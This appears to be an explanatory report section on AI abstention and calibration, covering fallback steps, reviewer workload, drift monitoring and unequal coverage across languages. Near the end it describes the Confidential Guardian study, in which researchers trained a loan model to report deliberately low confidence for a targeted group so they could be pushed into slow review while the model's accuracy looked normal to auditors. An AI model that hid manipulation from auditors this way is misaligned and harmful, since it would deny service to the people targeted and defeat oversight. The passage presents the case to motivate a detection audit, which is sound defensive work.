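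Some users need an accurate probability more than a yes or no. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but a doctor would plan care differently for a risk of 30% than for a risk of 1%. An ordinary confidence threshold also tends to withhold predictions for patients with middling risks, who may be the ones the doctor most needs help with.

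Fisch and colleagues therefore trained a second model to withhold a probability when it is likely to be wrong. The aim, called selective calibration, is for the reported probabilities to be accurate, so that about 70% of patients with a reported risk of 70% develop cancer. To prepare for shifts in the data, they trained the second model on many artificially altered versions of the training data. Averaged over levels of coverage, calibration error was 18% to 25% lower than with ordinary confidence thresholds. The method is not guaranteed to work on changes unlike the simulated ones, and it predates most of today's language models. The distinction between correct answers and correct probabilities is still useful, because a builder should know which of them users need before choosing what to withhold.

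### What happens after an abstention

"I don't know" is often a poor place to stop. The best next step depends on why the system is unsure:

| Reason for doubt | Next step | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing or may be out of date | Search for evidence | The model misreads a real source |
| The request is ambiguous | Ask the user | The user doesn't know either, or gives up |
| The evidence conflicts | Run an independent check | The checker makes the same mistake |
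| There is no time to find out | Use a safe default | The default isn't safe in this situation |
| The decision is serious, or the other steps have failed | Pass the case to a person | The person is overloaded or simply accepts the system's answer |

When a calculator or a database can check an answer, it is usually a better check than a second language model. Rao and Callison-Burch (cited by Saeed and colleagues) found that fast decision models tend to be wrong on the same items as the larger language models used to check them.

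Safe defaults need testing too, because they can cause harm. Slowing down is a sensible default for a self-driving car in a car park, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway could cause a crash. Refusing a loan costs the lender little, but it may mean that the applicant loses a home.

A second attempt also needs its own threshold. Suppose a system answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 3% of those wrong. It then searches for answers to the other 400 and answers 250 of them, getting 10% of those wrong. In total, 18 + 25 = 43 of its 850 answers are wrong, or 5.1%. The system misses a 5% target even though its first stage was well within it. The builder should test the whole sequence on fresh cases, since the user sees only the final answer.

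An agent that stops halfway can leave things worse than if it had never started. If it cancels a customer's flight and then abstains because it is unsure which new one to book, the customer has no flight. The agent should therefore check its confidence in the whole plan before taking the first step it can't undo. *SafeGround* (2026) applies the same kind of upper bound to models that locate buttons and other items on a screen, and escalates the uncertain cases.

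Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend stronger responses as the risk rises: logging more, then pausing, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action, and finally isolating the system. They want a separate program, which the agent can't alter, to check each action before it takes effect. They also argue that a system should be credited as behaving reliably when it notices a gap in its reasoning and abstains.

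### The work that reaches people

A high threshold can send people a lot of unnecessary work. In the language study, gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model, sorted requests to a voice assistant into 59 types. With a threshold of 0.9, it handled 59% of English requests and 36% of Swahili ones automatically. About 5% of its automatic answers to English requests were wrong.

Yao and colleagues calculate how many correct answers the threshold holds back:

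correct but withheld = accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective risk)

For English, this is 78% − 59% × 0.949, or about 22% of all requests. For Swahili, it is 32%. Of every 1,000 English requests, people would receive 410, including about 220 for which the model had already chosen the right type. Of every 1,000 Swahili requests, they would receive 640, including 320 that the model had right. At three minutes per request, people would spend about 20 hours on the English requests and 32 on the Swahili ones.

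The model got about 220 of every 1,000 requests wrong, and the English threshold caught all but about 30 of those errors. Whether that justifies 20 hours of work depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and for a request to play music it probably doesn't.

The choice of confidence threshold has to account for staff capacity. If reviewers can handle 300 cases a day and the system sends them 410, the queue keeps growing, and they may start approving cases without reading them. The builder can lower the threshold and accept more errors, hire more reviewers, or find a confidence score that better separates correct answers from wrong ones.

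Passing a case to a person helps only if the person decides better than the system would have. Yao and colleagues measured which requests would go to people, not what people would then do with them, and the SHIFT-JEV experiments involved no users, so neither study shows that people use information about a model's uncertainty well. Pan and colleagues describe one risk, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In their example, a maintenance assistant finds an outdated procedure and presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

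A company can test whether confidence scores help its own reviewers by giving two groups the same cases and proposed answers, but showing the scores to only one group. Suppose the group without scores overrules 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, while the group with scores overrules 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. The scores have made the reviewers more suspicious, but no better at telling which answers to doubt. If the second group had overruled 60% of wrong answers but still only 10% of right ones, the scores would have helped.

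It is also worth testing whether reviewers do better when they write down their own answer before seeing the system's. This takes longer but makes it harder to approve a wrong answer out of habit.

### Monitoring in use

A threshold that meets its target at first may miss it a few months later. Saeed and colleagues tested several alarms on simulated streams of 200 ordinary cases followed by 200 that included shifted ones. When all of the later cases came from new subjects, an alarm based on how far inputs were from familiar ones went off in 97% to 98% of streams, after about a dozen cases.

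That alarm and those based on confidence almost never detected a change in the mix of correct answers. If a news sorter starts to receive mostly sports stories, each story still looks ordinary and the model is as confident as before. A different alarm counts how often the model has picked each option in the last 50 cases and compares those counts with the usual ones. It detected 95% of these changes with the smaller model and 99% with the larger, after about 36 cases. It needs no labels, so it costs almost nothing to run. When nothing had changed, it still went off in 6% of streams with the smaller model and 10% with the larger.

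An alarm doesn't correct errors by itself, so SHIFT-JEV switched to a stricter threshold after an alarm. On general-knowledge questions, this reduced the share of streams over the 10% error target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one, so someone still has to check the answers.

The best way to find confident errors is to audit a random sample of confident answers. Suppose a system's confident answers are normally wrong 3% of the time, and staff check 100 of them every week. If they raise an alarm at 8 or more errors, about 1% of weeks will bring a false alarm. If the true error rate rises to 10%, they have about a 79% chance of noticing in the first week. The staff should check answers against an outside source, because the errors they are looking for sound right.

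Counts of complaints or incidents need to be divided by the amount of use. Pan and colleagues analysed reports of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode during test drives in California. The companies ranked differently by total events than by events per mile. Similarly, 20 complaints about 40,000 answers is a better result than 10 complaints about 10,000.

It helps to write down in advance what each finding will lead to:

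- If confidence is too high but still ranks answers well, refit the correction on newly labelled cases, then certify a new threshold on different ones.
- If confidence no longer ranks answers well, stop answering that kind of case until there is a better score.
- If no threshold meets the target, withdraw the system from that use.
- If anyone changes the model, prompt, documents or tools, retest the affected parts before relying on earlier results, as Pan and colleagues advise.

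Recertification needs enough data. Saeed and colleagues updated their models for new tasks and certified new thresholds on 160 cases per task. On the tweets, the smaller model then answered only 1.2% of inputs and got 40% of those wrong, while the larger answered 7.3% and got 27% of those wrong. Each new certification can also be wrong. Over twelve independent monthly certifications at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one bad threshold is up to 46%, so a builder who recertifies often should use a stricter confidence level for each certification.

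### When abstention denies service

A common objection to abstention is that it can give some people worse service while looking like caution. The language study shows that this can happen without bad intent. In that study, gpt-6-luna correctly sorted "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with confidences of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker got an immediate answer. Across the three companies' systems, the English version of a request cleared the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average than the version in another language, even when both got the right answer.

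Even when each language had its own threshold, set to give a 5% error rate, English coverage was still 17 to 19 points above the average of the others. Translating requests into English beforehand reduced the gap at the 0.9 threshold to about one point, but English still had higher coverage when each language had its own threshold. Yao and colleagues recommend that companies report coverage for each language at the threshold they use.

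A company could also create such a gap on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away a certain group but fears an investigation if it rejects them openly. It trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for them, then sends them through a slow, demanding review until they give up.

The researchers built such a model to show that this works. They trained it in the usual way to predict whether most applicants would repay a loan. But for applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, they trained it to give the correct outcome a probability of only about 60%. The model still predicted the right outcome for 94% of this group, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

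The proposed audit looks for people about whom the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. The auditor supplies labelled cases and checks each bin of the model's reliability diagram, which reveals much more than checking the average. In the loan model, expected calibration error (ECE) over all applicants rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, but the gap in the bin around 60% confidence was 0.11.

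A dishonest lender could give the auditor false confidence scores. To prevent this, the audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the lender prove cryptographically that the scores came from a particular model without revealing the model. The proof took about 0.4 seconds per case for the loan model, so 1,000 cases would take about 7 minutes. For a larger image model, the estimated time was 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000 cases.

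The audit has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It misses the manipulation if the auditor's cases include too few people from the targeted group. It also can't prove intent, because a model may be badly calibrated without anyone having manipulated it, so a failed audit is only a reason to investigate. And it may miss unequal service like that in the language study, where gpt-6-luna's ECE was about the same in every language but its coverage differed by up to 32 points.

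The audit also does not cover what happens after the system abstains. A lender with perfectly calibrated scores could still leave those applicants waiting for months. To detect this, a regulator would need to know how often the system abstains for each group, how long those applicants wait, and how many of them eventually get the loan.
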